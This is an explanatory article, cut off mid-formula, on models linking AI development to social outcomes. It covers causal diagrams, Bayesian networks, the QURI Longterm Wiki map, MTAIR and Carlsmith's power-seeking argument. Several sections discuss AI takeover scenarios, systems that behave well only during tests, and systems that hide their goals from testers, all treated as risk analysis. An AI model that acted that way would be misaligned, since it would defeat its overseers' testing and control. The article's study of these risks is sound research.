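# AI transition models: mapping the paths from AI development to its effects on society

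## What is an AI transition model?

An AI transition model is a structured account of how the development of artificial intelligence (AI) affects society. It shows how important causes, such as spending on computer chips or the strictness of the law, lead to outcomes of interest, such as economic growth, wages or a catastrophe. Transition models can be diagrams, networks of probabilities or computer simulations that run on equations.

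Researchers build these models because progress in AI affects society only through intermediate steps. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop paper, treats the capabilities of AI systems as sources of risk, not as risks in themselves. A higher test score leads to harm only through a chain of causes that also includes the people who use the system, the targets they choose and the conditions around them. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which draws on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research, includes among its priorities analytical frameworks that connect AI capabilities to later effects on cybersecurity and society.

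### A small map

A simple map might connect five variables in a loop. Firms' investment in AI buys computing power, or compute. More compute raises the share of work tasks that AI systems can do. When firms hand those tasks to AI, this automation raises output, the total value of the goods and services that the economy produces. Part of the larger output goes back into investment. A sixth variable, regulation, is outside the loop. For example, a law might bar AI systems from some tasks they could perform, such as medical diagnosis.

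A driver is a quantity or condition that the model treats as a cause. Compute and regulation are both drivers in this map. An outcome is an end result that the model is meant to explain, which here is output. A link is a claim that one variable changes another. Regulation acts on the link between the tasks AI can do and the tasks it actually does. A feedback loop is a chain of links that returns to its starting variable and so strengthens or dampens change. This map contains one because output leads back to investment.

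A model's structure consists of its variables, the links between them and the form of each link. Its parameters are the numbers that set the strength of the links, such as the percentage of output that firms invest. If two modellers share a structure but disagree about a parameter, better data may settle the disagreement. But if one believes that automation also creates new tasks for people, and the other's model has no such link, changing the parameters on the existing links will not reconcile their models.

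### Compute, training and inference

Engineers count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. *GATE* (2025), a simulation of AI and the economy by the research organisation Epoch AI, uses the NVIDIA H100, a chip for AI training, as an example. It lists the chip's price as about $30,000 and its capacity as about 3 × 10²² FLOP a year, so one dollar of hardware buys roughly 10¹⁸ FLOP a year. Large buyers pay more per unit of compute because they also need power, cooling and fast connections between the chips.

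AI developers use compute for training and inference. In training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a model (its weights) until the model performs well. Inference means running the trained model to do tasks. Training is a fixed cost because developers can copy the finished weights to any number of machines, whereas inference costs money at every use. Training compute therefore has the most influence on which tasks AI can do, and inference compute has the most influence on how much of that work it does.

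The division is not clean. A model that tries many answers to a problem and keeps the best can match a model with a larger training run. In an example from Epoch AI, 100 times more inference makes a model trained with 10³⁰ FLOP equivalent to one trained with 10³¹. Beyond a few powers of ten, extra inference cannot replace training.

Algorithms are also becoming more efficient. According to the studies that Epoch AI cites, the physical compute needed to reach a fixed test score halves roughly every 9 to 16 months. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying physical compute by algorithmic efficiency. If a developer doubles its hardware in a year in which its algorithms become twice as efficient, its effective compute quadruples. The measure is convenient because one number covers both hardware and software, but it is crude. Epoch AI acknowledges that it leaves out the supply and quality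 of training data and ignores the possibility that a new algorithm helps more at one scale of compute than at another.

### One map in three forms

A causal loop diagram shows the small map with a box for each variable and an arrow for each link. A plus sign on an arrow means that the two variables move in the same direction, and a minus sign means that they move in opposite directions. The Systems Thinker's *Fine-Tuning Your Causal Loop Diagrams* gives a quick way to classify a loop by counting its minus signs. An even number makes the loop reinforcing, so it strengthens change, and an odd number makes it balancing, so it dampens change. The loop from investment through compute and automation to output and back has no minus signs, so it is reinforcing. If job losses from automation lead voters to demand tighter regulation, then more automation brings more regulation (plus) and more regulation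 brings less automation (minus), which makes a balancing loop. Counting gives the wrong answer if someone mislabels a link, so it is safer to trace a change all the way round the loop.

A diagram lets readers ask which variables matter, where the loops are and where a policy could act, but it cannot show which of two opposing loops will dominate or how likely any outcome is.

To estimate how likely outcomes are, modellers use a Bayesian network, which attaches conditional probabilities to the arrows. These are the chances of each state of a variable, given the states of the variables that point to it. In an example with invented numbers, AI has a 50 per cent chance of becoming able to do most office tasks within ten years. If it does, the chance of wide use is 80 per cent; if it doesn't, the chance is zero. Rapid economic growth has a 60 per cent chance with wide use and a 10 per cent chance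 without it. The chance of wide use is therefore 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the chance of rapid growth is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.30. A law that cuts the 80 per cent to 40 per cent lowers the chance of rapid growth to 0.20.

One can also use the network to reason from an outcome back to its causes. If rapid growth occurs and there is no such law, the probability that AI is in wide use rises from 0.4 to 0.24 / 0.30 = 0.8.

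This form cannot include the loop, however. Barbrook-Johnson and Penn (2023), in *Seven methods for mapping systems*, describe these networks as strictly acyclic, so the modeller has to remove the arrow from output back to investment. Kelly, Jakeman and colleagues (2013), in *Selecting among five common modelling approaches for integrated environmental assessment and management*, describe a partial remedy, which is to repeat the variables for successive periods so that output in one year feeds investment in the next. They also raise two cautions that apply to AI. The probabilities express uncertainty about the parameters but not about the structure, unless the modeller builds rival structures and compares them. Most networks also sort continuous quantities into a few states, which can mislead where extreme cases are of interest, as they are in studying AI catastrophes.

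Equations bring the loop back. Let output start at 100 and effective compute at 10 units, again with invented parameters:

- Investment: I(t) = 0.1 × Y(t). Firms put a tenth of each year's output, Y, into AI.
- Compute: C(t+1) = C(t) + I(t). Each unit of investment adds one unit of compute to the existing stock.
- Tasks AI can do: a(t) = 0.2 × log₁₀(C(t) / 10). Every tenfold rise in compute opens another 20 per cent of tasks to AI, up to 100 per cent. Epoch AI uses a logarithmic pattern of the same kind.
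- Tasks AI does: d(t) = (1 − r) × a(t). Regulation closes a fraction r of the feasible tasks.
- Output: Y(t) = 100 × (1 + d(t)). Full automation would double output.

In the first year compute rises from 10 to 20 units, AI becomes able to do 0.2 × log₁₀(2), or 6 per cent, of tasks, and without regulation output reaches 106. A tenth of that buys 10.6 more units of compute, and the calculation starts again. After three years, three versions of the policy give these results:

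| Policy | Tasks AI can do | Tasks AI does | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 12.4% | 12.4% | 112.4 |
| Law closes half of the feasible tasks to AI (r = 0.5) | 12.2% | 6.1% | 106.1 |
| Law halves the compute that investment buys | 8.1% | 8.1% | 108.1 |

A simulation like this can be used to estimate how large effects will be, how soon they will arrive and how they would change under different conditions. Here the law on tasks reduces output more than the law on compute does, but it hardly slows the growth in what AI can do. That result depends on the numbers and also on the structure of the model, in which firms invest a fixed share of total output. If firms instead invested according to the revenue they expected from AI, a law that closed half the market would hold back compute as well.

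Kelly and colleagues point to further weaknesses of such simulations. A single run does not show how uncertain its results are, so the modeller has to run the simulation many times with different inputs. Modern software also makes it easy to add variables, and a doubtful feedback loop can produce complicated behaviour that does not occur in the real world.

### Origins

Most of these methods are older than the current interest in AI. Jay Forrester founded system dynamics, which Kelly and colleagues trace to his 1961 work. The method combines feedback control theory, the study of decision-making, and computer simulation. Its models consist of stocks, which accumulate, and flows, which raise or lower the stocks. In the equations above, compute is a stock and the yearly purchases are a flow. Other researchers later applied the method to the world economy and its natural resources.

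The integrated assessment model, a simulation that joins models from several disciplines, comes from climate economics. In the climate version, economic activity produces emissions, emissions warm the climate, and warming damages the economy. GATE applies the same design to AI. Argument diagrams come from AI risk research, where the Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) mapped the claims on which predictions of catastrophe depend.

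### Timelines, scenarios and lists of risks

A timeline forecast gives a date. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, reviewed such forecasts for the research organisation RAND. Most concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the review defines mainly as AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site whose definition is somewhat easier to meet, the median date moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Even when a model with many links produces the date, an official cannot learn from the date alone what a new law would change. Sarma and colleagues similarly criticise bare probabilities, because someone who learns that an event has a 20 per cent chance still does not know whether a particular action would change that chance.

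A scenario story follows one course of events, such as a company building a powerful system, a government reacting, and a rival state responding. Planners can prepare for those events in detail, but they cannot tell from the story what would have happened if the government had reacted differently. To a modeller, a scenario is one consistent combination of driver values and the events that follow from it. Each row of the table above is one such scenario, and the same equations can produce any number of others.

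A list of risks contains outcomes but not the steps that lead to them. For example, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* summarises California's Senate Bill 53 as concerning risks that could plausibly contribute to an event with more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. This defines an outcome fairly exactly, but one needs a model to explain how an AI system might bring it about and at which step a safeguard would interrupt the process.

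### Capability, deployment and societal transformation

Forecasts about AI often seem to conflict when they concern different points along the chain. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages:

- Capability existence: a system with a given ability exists for the first time, probably inside the company that developed it.
- Operational deployment: the ability has become part of widely used products or ways of working, but broad social effects have not yet appeared.
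- Societal transformation onset: AI begins to have measurable, large-scale effects on productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states.

A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 may therefore both be right. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Part of that 69-year gap may reflect an expected delay in deployment, and part probably comes from the wording of the questions. Sarma and colleagues also report that framing the same definition differently can move estimates by ten to 15 years.

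Productivity gains across American manufacturing lagged the adoption of electricity by two to four decades, which is some reason to expect long delays with AI. Sarma and colleagues doubt that AI will have the same lag, because companies can distribute software almost instantly and capable systems might speed up their own adoption. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. This is good evidence that deployment can be fast, but much weaker evidence about transformation, because a count of users does not measure what they produce.

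Most forecasting methods deal with capability. The social effects of AI also depend on the cost of running the systems, the law, and firms' willingness to reorganise their work, which a model of capability alone leaves out. In the small map, AI is capable of 12.4 per cent of tasks after three years if there is no regulation, and 12.2 per cent if regulation bars it from half of those tasks. Capability is almost the same in both cases, but the gain in output is twice as large without regulation.

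Starting from compute alone is even cruder. Regulators can observe training compute more easily than capability, but Sarma and colleagues warn that compute does not determine what a system can do, and that a legal threshold encourages developers to stay just below it.

Some effects can occur before an AI system is widely deployed. A system that can break into computer networks may do serious damage while only a few people have access to it. Sarma and colleagues therefore advise governments to base safety and security measures on what AI systems can do, and to base labour and education policy on the economic effects as they appear, since these give governments more time to observe and adjust.

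## Which drivers and outcomes does a broad map contain?

The small map stops at economic output. A modeller needs many more drivers to also cover war, the misuse of AI and the loss of human control. One map that attempts this is the "AI Transition Model", which the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI) began publishing in 2025 in the Longterm Wiki, an online reference work about AI and the long-term future. QURI is a small nonprofit that made software for estimation and forecasting. Language models wrote the wiki, and many of its numbers may be their guesses. The map's design is still instructive because any map this broad runs into similar problems.

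### The parts of the map

The map runs from root factors, which are broad drivers, through scenarios to outcomes. Longterm Wiki's *Parameter Table*, in a copy from February 2026, divides seven root factors into 22 components:

| Root factor | Components |
|---|---|
| Misalignment potential | Technical AI safety; AI governance; lab safety practices |
| Civilizational competence | Governance; epistemics; adaptability |
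| AI capabilities | Compute; algorithms; adoption |
| Transition turbulence | Economic stability; racing intensity |
| AI uses | Recursive AI capabilities; industries; governments; coordination |
| Misuse potential | Biological, cyber, robot and surprise threat exposure |
| AI ownership | Countries; companies; shareholders |

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals that people did not intend. Epistemics is a society's ability to form accurate beliefs. Racing intensity is how hard companies or countries compete to be first. Recursive AI capabilities involve using AI to build better AI, and surprise threats are dangers that nobody has foreseen.

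The root factors lead to three scenarios, which have nine variants between them:

- AI takeover: AI systems take control from people, either rapidly or gradually.
- Human-caused catastrophe: a state or a rogue actor, such as a terrorist group, uses AI to do enormous harm.
- Long-term lock-in: some feature of society becomes permanent or nearly so. The variants are economic power, political power, epistemics, values and suffering.

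The scenarios lead to two outcomes, which Longterm Wiki's *Ultimate Outcomes* defines as existential catastrophe (whether one occurs) and long-term trajectory (the expected value of the future). It rejects a third outcome, the smoothness of the transition, because it treats turbulence as a pathway to the other two. That choice is about values as much as structure, because a decade of mass unemployment then counts only if it changes the chance of catastrophe or the value of the far future. Many voters would want to count it for its own sake.

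The wiki also uses some terms differently from most modellers. It calls variables "parameters" and types of event, such as a takeover, "scenarios".

### From a law to a catastrophe

Suppose a government requires independent testers to examine every powerful AI system before its release. The law belongs to the AI governance component, which Longterm Wiki's *AI Governance* defines as external controls on misalignment, such as regulations, oversight bodies and rules on liability. One path from there to an outcome is:

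AI governance → misalignment potential → AI takeover → existential catastrophe

The law lowers misalignment potential if the testers can recognise a system with unintended goals and stop its release. It has little effect if the system behaves well only during tests, or if the developer keeps the system for its own use. Lower misalignment potential makes a takeover less likely, because fewer systems have goals that would lead them to seize control. Whether a takeover ends in catastrophe depends on what the systems do with their power.

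Drawing the path helps locate disagreements. Someone who thinks testers will always miss the dangerous systems rejects the link from governance to misalignment. Someone who thinks no AI system could seize power rejects the link from misalignment to takeover. Both might oppose the law, but evidence that tests work would change only the first person's mind.

Longterm Wiki also lists AI governance as increasing the likelihood of all three scenarios: strongly for AI takeover, moderately for lock-in and weakly for human-caused catastrophe. The takeover entry contradicts its definition of AI governance, since regulation and oversight are supposed to reduce misalignment. These effects most likely belong to the parent factor, misalignment potential, which makes a takeover more likely. The lock-in entry is easier to defend, because a government with tight control over AI could use that control to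 stay in power.

### Why the map contains quantities and not risks

The map includes racing intensity, a quantity that can rise or fall, where a list of risks might include "an arms race between AI companies". A rival's breakthrough can raise it, and an agreement on minimum safety tests can lower it. A policymaker can then ask how much a measure would reduce racing, which is easier to answer than whether the risk is real. The modeller can also use the same variable in several scenarios without describing the race again for each.

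Every variable needs a clear direction, so that readers know whether a high value is good or bad. Technical AI safety is good when it is high and misalignment potential is bad when it is high, so the link between them needs a minus sign. Some components have no clear direction. Coordination between governments could slow a dangerous race, but it could also help a group of states hold on to power permanently. Cairn Wiki's *AI Transition Model Style Guide*, an April 2026 copy of the map's drafting rules that uses another name for the wiki, allows "mixed" effects in diagrams. That label is more accurate than a forced plus or minus, but a modeller can't calculate with it.

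### The ratings

Each component has four scores from 0 to 100. Changeability is how much people can alter the component, x-risk impact is its effect on existential risk, and trajectory impact is its effect on the long-term future. Uncertainty has the vaguest definition. The style guide defines it as how uncertain the component is, which could mean uncertainty about its present level, its future course or the size of its effects.

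A selection from Longterm Wiki shows the range:

| Component | Changeability | Uncertainty | X-risk impact | Trajectory impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety | 45 | 60 | 85 | 70 |
| AI governance | 55 | 50 | 60 | 75 |
| Lab safety practices | 65 | 40 | 50 | 45 |
| Racing intensity | 50 | 45 | 65 | 50 |
| Biological threat exposure | 45 | 60 | 80 | 40 |
| Recursive AI capabilities | 35 | 70 | 85 | 90 |
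| Algorithms | 20 | 55 | 75 | 85 |
| Surprise threat exposure | 20 | 85 | 70 | 55 |
| Shareholders | 30 | 40 | 25 | 60 |
| Compute | – | – | – | – |

The scenario variants also have scores. Rapid takeover scores 95 for x-risk impact and 40 for changeability, while gradual takeover scores 80 and 55.

The blank row for compute is strange, because compute is among the easiest drivers to measure and is where investment enters the small map. An April 2026 copy of Longterm Wiki's *Parameter Table* has the same numbers, and the row is still blank, as are the rows for all five variants of lock-in. The table has a filter for x-risk impact above 70, which selects four components and three scenario variants. Compute and lock-in cannot pass the filter because they have no score, so a hurried reader could assume they are unimportant. The filter also excludes surprise threats and rogue actors, which score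 exactly 70.

Effort should do the most good where a component is both changeable and important, so the two scores could be combined into a list of priorities, but the ranking depends on the method. Adding changeability to x-risk impact puts technical AI safety first, biological threats second and recursive AI capabilities third. Multiplying them keeps the same top two but drops recursive AI capabilities to sixth, behind AI governance, lab safety practices and racing intensity. The wiki gives no basis for choosing between these methods, because the scores have no units. An impact score of 60 does not mean that governance could remove 60 per cent of the risk, or that it matters twice as much as a component that scores 30. Multiplying would make sense if changeability measured how far a given budget could move a component, and impact measured how much the risk fell with each step of that movement.

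### Where the numbers come from

Ozzie Gooen, who founded QURI and made the wiki, says language models generated all of it, mostly through Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic. He calls it somewhat opinionated. It is meant to reflect roughly the median view among longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future, and effective altruists, who try to find the most effective ways of doing good. Anthropic's model Claude estimated many of the percentages and letter grades, and Gooen warns that any without a citation may well be guesses.

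The scores in the table have no citations, so his warning applies to them too. All 100 are multiples of five, as one would expect from rough judgement. The style guide requires a justification for every rating, but the page on AI governance only converts the scores into words, so that 55 becomes "moderately changeable". An April 2026 copy of that page also presents US Executive Order 14110 as an emerging framework, although President Trump had revoked the order in January 2025. Nobody can check a number that comes without a method, however good language models are at forecasting. Even if Claude had reproduced the median view of longtermists perfectly, the scores would still describe the opinions of only one community.

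Gooen estimates that a basic page costs about $3 to $6 and a better one perhaps $10 to $30. One person can therefore afford a very broad map, but people who know each subject still have to check it. The wiki's software is little help with this. Its automatic summary of the AI governance page describes the page as having no actual content, because the software cannot read the scores on it.

The map's structure is also unsettled. The style guide gives five examples of top-level factors: AI capabilities, AI safety, human control, societal response and transition turbulence. Only AI capabilities and transition turbulence match any of the seven factors in the table. Longterm Wiki's *Misalignment Potential* lists alignment robustness, interpretability coverage and human oversight quality as that factor's key parameters, but the table gives it three different components. Gooen did tell readers to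 expect inconsistent terms in an early and experimental project, but a modeller who wanted to build on the map would still have to choose a version first.

That choice may stay open. Gooen started QURI in 2019 and announced about seven years later that it was entering maintenance mode, with no full-time employees and no new research or software. He left to work on AI safety at Google DeepMind. QURI will keep Guesstimate, Squiggle Hub and RoastMyPost running and will close Foretold.io and Metaforecast. The Longterm Wiki is on neither list. Gooen has described the wiki as partly a personal project, so he or others might continue it, but he didn't commit in the announcement to filling in the blank rows.

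### Does governance appear twice?

Governance, a component of civilizational competence, can mean a state's general ability to make and enforce decisions. AI governance, a component of misalignment potential, can mean the state's rules for AI. These are worth separating because a state might be competent in general and have no AI law. Governments also appear under AI uses, which can refer to a state's own use of AI, and countries appear under AI ownership, which can refer to a state's possession of AI systems.

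When one event affects several components, a modeller can count its effect twice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI takeover has a 10 per cent chance and that a capable safety regulator would cut the chance by a fifth, to 8 per cent. A modeller who enters the regulator under both AI governance and general governance, and applies the cut each time, gets 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 6.4 per cent. The regulator then appears to reduce the chance by 3.6 percentage points, when the true reduction is 2.

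An extra arrow from general governance to AI governance would solve part of the problem. Competent states would then reduce misalignment through the laws they pass, and the modeller would count the reduction only once. Strict boundaries also help. Under the style guide, each component's definition should specify what the component includes and excludes. The definition of AI governance excludes the internal practices of AI companies but sets no boundary with general governance.

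Epistemics also appears twice, as a component of civilizational competence and as a variant of lock-in. This repetition could be legitimate, because a society that is bad at forming accurate beliefs may fail to stop a government or company from controlling its information, which would make its beliefs even less accurate. But a layout that runs only from factors to scenarios to outcomes can't show this feedback loop.

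### Links that are true by definition

Some links in the map are true by definition, whereas a causal link is a claim that could turn out to be false. Longterm Wiki defines misalignment potential as the likelihood that AI systems will pursue unintended goals, and describes it as an aggregate of technical and organisational factors. If it is simply a combination of those factors, then better technical safety must lower it, just as a better mark in one exam raises a student's average. How much a particular safety technique changes what AI systems do is a factual question.

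The links from scenarios to outcomes have a similar weakness. A rapid AI takeover has an x-risk impact score of 95, but if every AI takeover counts as an existential catastrophe, the score should be 100 by definition. If some takeovers don't count, the score is a claim about how people would fare under AI rule, and it needs an argument. A future of locked-in suffering is also bad by definition, so an arrow from it to a poor long-term trajectory adds no information.

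Definitional links can be useful in models. Economists, for example, keep their accounts consistent with identities such as the one that makes total output the sum of consumption, investment, government spending and net exports. But drawing an identity as a causal arrow and labelling it "strong" makes a long path look better supported than it is. On the path from the testing law to catastrophe, most of the factual content is in two claims: that testers can keep dangerous systems out of use, and that such systems could otherwise seize control. A modeller can find the arrows that are true by definition by asking what observation would show each arrow to be wrong.

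### What can be measured?

Cairn Wiki describes parameters as measurable variables, such as racing intensity, interpretability coverage and the safety-capability gap. These are much harder to measure than compute, or than adoption, which surveys of firms can estimate.

Racing intensity has no natural unit, so a researcher would need a proxy, such as the number of weeks developers spend on safety tests before they release a system. A fall in that number could result from fiercer competition or from faster testing. Interpretability coverage is presumably the share of an AI system's internal workings that researchers can explain, but they have no agreed way to count the total. The safety-capability gap is the difference between two quantities that have no common scale. Surprise threats are the hardest to measure, because a threat leaves the category as soon as someone identifies it. The best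 available evidence would be how often past technologies produced dangers that nobody had predicted.

The style guide has a separate category for metrics, which are quantitative indicators that people track over time, and good metrics could stand in for some of these variables. A more basic problem is that none of the table's four scores gives a component's current level. They describe only how changeable, uncertain and influential it is. For example, the table gives racing intensity a changeability of 50 but doesn't show how intense the race is now. Without starting values, nobody could run the QURI map as a simulation, even if every score were correct.

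### Overlapping scenarios and outcomes

The three scenarios can overlap. A dictator who used AI weapons to destroy rival states and then ruled permanently would bring about both a human-caused catastrophe and a lock-in of political power. An AI system that took control and kept it would produce both a takeover and a lock-in. This overlap is not itself a mistake, because the wiki calls its scenarios pathways, and pathways may cross. But it means that adding up their probabilities overstates the chance that at least one of them occurs. If takeover has a 10 per cent chance, human-caused catastrophe 5 per cent and lock-in 15 per cent, the sum is 30 per cent. If half of the takeovers are also lock-ins, and there is no other overlap, the chance that at least one of the three occurs is 25 per cent.

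Longterm Wiki's possible futures include a best case of aligned AI, a smooth transition and flourishing, but none of the three scenarios leads there. In this map, a good future comes only from avoiding terrible outcomes. Faster medical research or higher incomes could also change the long-term trajectory, but neither has its own pathway.

The two outcomes overlap as well. Longterm Wiki first calls them "genuinely orthogonal", meaning independent of each other, and later "partially independent". Its own examples rule out full independence, because after extinction there is no trajectory left to assess. The expected value of the future depends on the chance of catastrophe:

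Expected value = (1 − p) × V + p × W

Here p is the probability of an existential catastrophe, V is the value of the future without one and W is its value after one. If p is 10 per cent, V is 80 on some scale and W is zero, the expected value is 72. A modeller who scores p and the expected value as separate outcomes counts the catastrophe twice. Defining long-term trajectory as V alone avoids this.

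That definition also explains how authoritarian control could reduce the risk of catastrophe but worsen the future, a trade-off the wiki mentions. If such control halved p to 5 per cent and lowered V from 80 to 50, the expected value would fall from 72 to 47.5. This calculation works only if permanent dictatorship counts as a bad trajectory rather than a catastrophe, as in the wiki's "safe dystopia" category. Many philosophers use "existential catastrophe" for any permanent destruction of humanity's prospects, including dictatorship, and on their definition the same policy might raise p.

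## How are arguments about AI risk turned into probabilities?

The scores in the QURI map have no units, so a modeller cannot combine them into a probability. Researchers who want a probability usually start from a written argument. They divide it into claims, work out how the claims depend on each other, and estimate how likely each one is. A short calculation then gives the chance of catastrophe, but the answer can depend heavily on how they divided the argument.

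### From a diagram to a model

In August 2019 Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah published *Clarifying Some Key Hypotheses in AI Alignment*, a diagram of disputed claims about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their overseers intend. Its boxes contain hypotheses, research approaches and disaster scenarios, and its arrows show which boxes count for or against others. One hypothesis is that capabilities will jump on the way to human-level AI. A jump would leave little time to correct mistakes, so someone who expects one has a reason to reject any safety plan that relies on fixing problems as they appear. Whether there will be a jump is therefore a crux, a question whose answer would change a person's conclusion about the plan.

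Readers pointed out that the diagram had no arrow from the claim that present machine learning methods can reach human-level AI to the scenario with many powerful AI systems. It also left out misuse and had no box for whether AI researchers will be careful by default. When a reader asked about one arrow, one of the diagram's two creators replied that he had not recorded the reason in detail and could no longer be certain of it.

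The MTAIR project expanded the diagram into a much larger map. David Manheim (2021), in *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*, presented it in a series of eight posts by several researchers, and a summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), followed a year later. The map consists of modules, each with its own smaller diagram:

- Analogies and general beliefs about intelligence, such as what human evolution suggests about machines.
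- Paths to high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which is roughly AI that can do almost all economically useful mental work. Progress in hardware, AI methods and neuroscience feeds into this module.
- Takeoff, which concerns whether capabilities then grow gradually or in jumps, and whether AI systems improve themselves.
- Learned optimisation, which concerns whether training produces "mesa-optimisers", systems that pursue goals of their own that the training process did not specify.
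- Safety research, which might make HLMI safe in advance or make it possible to correct its behaviour later.
- Failures. In one kind, an AI system or a coalition gains a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. In the other, people lose control bit by bit.

The analogies inform estimates of when HLMI will arrive and how fast it will improve. Those estimates, together with the modules on learned optimisation and safety research, determine how likely each failure is.

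An arrow in MTAIR means that information about one claim changes the probability of another. This is weaker than the causal links in the small map. For example, a falling barometer is evidence that a storm is coming, but pushing the needle back up does not prevent the storm. A policymaker therefore cannot assume that changing what the first box describes would change what the second box describes.

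The team built the map in Analytica, a commercial program in which each box can also contain a number or a formula. Given a probability distribution for every input, Analytica can run a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws random values from these distributions thousands of times and records how often each result occurs. The team planned to ask experts for the inputs and then calculate, for example, the probability that HLMI arrives by a given date or that a particular failure occurs.

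The project's software could accept probabilities for the whole map, but the experts had not supplied them. Manheim explained in *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* that experts first had to agree on what their terms meant, because two people who define "mesa-optimiser" differently are answering different questions. The team therefore designed a card-sorting exercise, in which experts group terms and talk through their reasons. It had tested the exercise internally but not yet with outside experts. Aryeh Englander, another leader of the project, also wrote that the team had not reached much of the quantitative work or the formal elicitation.

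### Carlsmith's six premises

The project did put numbers on a much smaller argument. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), a report he first made public in 2021, Joe Carlsmith asks whether AI systems will take power from humanity by 2070. He is concerned with "APS" systems, which have advanced capabilities, make and carry out plans, and understand their strategic situation. His argument has six premises:

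| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems. | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and use them. | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build attractive ones that do. | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do enormous damage, say over $1 trillion. | 65% | 13.5% |
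| 5. This grows until humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The loss of power is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

The full calculation is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5 per cent. Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent in 2022.

Multiplying these numbers does not require the premises to be independent. The chance of A and B is the chance of A multiplied by the chance of B given A, which is the chain rule of probability. The 40 per cent for premise 5 is Carlsmith's estimate for a world where APS systems exist, are hard to make safe and have already done great damage. Someone who estimated premise 5 without assuming those conditions would get the wrong product.

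Carlsmith's 5 per cent covers only disasters caused by power-seeking AI, so other dangers, such as people misusing an obedient system, need a separate estimate. He also places less weight than some writers do on extremely rapid progress, self-improving AI, and a single actor coming to dominate the world.

Participants in a later workshop on the model disliked some of the premises. The premise about a trillion dollars of damage fits a violent takeover better than a quiet one, in which people legally hand power to AI systems. Premise 3 also leaves open whether some developers have built safe APS systems, which could help defend against the dangerous ones. A person who estimates premise 5 has to average over worlds with and without these safe systems, which is hard to do in one's head.

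### Bayesian networks and shared causes

The arrows of a Bayesian network, which never form a loop, make dependence between claims explicit. Each variable has a conditional probability table, with one row for every combination of states of its "parents", the variables that point to it. A variable with three yes-or-no parents needs eight rows, and one with ten parents needs 1,024. The probability of any complete state of the network is the product of one entry from each table:

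P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance, to use an invented figure, that AI systems can hide their goals from the people who test them. This ability affects two premises, because a system that can hide its goals is more likely to pass the developer's tests, and people are less likely to notice and contain it afterwards.

| Premise | If systems can hide their goals | If they cannot |
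|---|---|---|
| A developer releases a dangerous system | 90% | 10% |
| People fail to contain a dangerous system | 90% | 10% |

Each premise has an overall probability of 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26 per cent. A modeller who treats the two as independent multiplies 0.26 by 0.26 and gets 6.8 per cent. The correct calculation considers the two possible worlds separately:

0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 17 per cent

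The independent version understates the risk by a factor of two and a half because it ignores that the release of a dangerous system is evidence that systems can hide their goals. That evidence raises the probability of hidden goals from 20 to 69 per cent, which raises the probability that containment fails from 26 to 65 per cent. A modeller who used 65 per cent for the second premise, as Carlsmith's method requires, would get the right answer (0.26 × 0.65 ≈ 17 per cent) without modelling the shared cause explicitly.

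The error grows with the number of premises. With a third premise that has the same table, the calculation that assumes independence gives 1.8 per cent, while the correct one gives 14.7 per cent.

Dependence between premises can also lower the risk. If the first dangerous release does visible damage and frightens governments into acting, containment becomes more likely to succeed, and the calculation that assumes independence overstates the danger. If a modeller knows only that each of two premises has a 26 per cent chance of being true, the chance that both are true could be anything from zero to 26 per cent.

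### Uncertain probabilities

Few people who assign a probability of 40 per cent to one of Carlsmith's premises would insist that 35 or 50 per cent was wrong. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, a 2023 article from the MTAIR project, describes a version of his argument, built in the modelling software Analytica, that replaces each single probability with a distribution. The article calls this uncertainty about a probability "meta-uncertainty".

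As a simpler case, suppose a catastrophe requires two premises to be true, each with a probability of 50 per cent. The chance of both is 25 per cent. Now suppose a modeller is unsure of each premise and thinks 10 per cent and 90 per cent are equally good estimates of its probability. The average for each premise is still 50 per cent, but the product has four equally likely values: 1, 9, 9 and 81 per cent. The uncertainty leaves the mean at 25 per cent but cuts the median by almost two-thirds, to 9 per cent.

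The same thing happens with Carlsmith's figures. As the modellers widened the distributions around his six numbers, the median chance of catastrophe fell from 5 per cent to about 0.75 per cent, while the mean hardly moved. Froolow, a pseudonymous writer, had used a similar calculation to argue that the risk is lower than it seems. The MTAIR article rightly rejects that reading. For someone unsure which estimate is correct, the chance of an event is the average of the estimates, weighted by their credibility. An official who compares a safety measure's cost with its expected benefit also needs the mean. In the two-premise example, an official who relied on the 9 per cent median would ignore most of the danger, which comes from the one case in four where the chance is 81 per cent.

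The median does matter for some questions, such as whether we are alone. The Drake equation estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying several uncertain factors. Wider uncertainty about these factors makes a number below one more likely, which is a good reason to think we may be alone, even if the average stays high.

The mean is stable only if the uncertainties are independent. For two uncertain quantities x and y, the rule is:

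E[xy] = E[x] × E[y] + cov(x, y)

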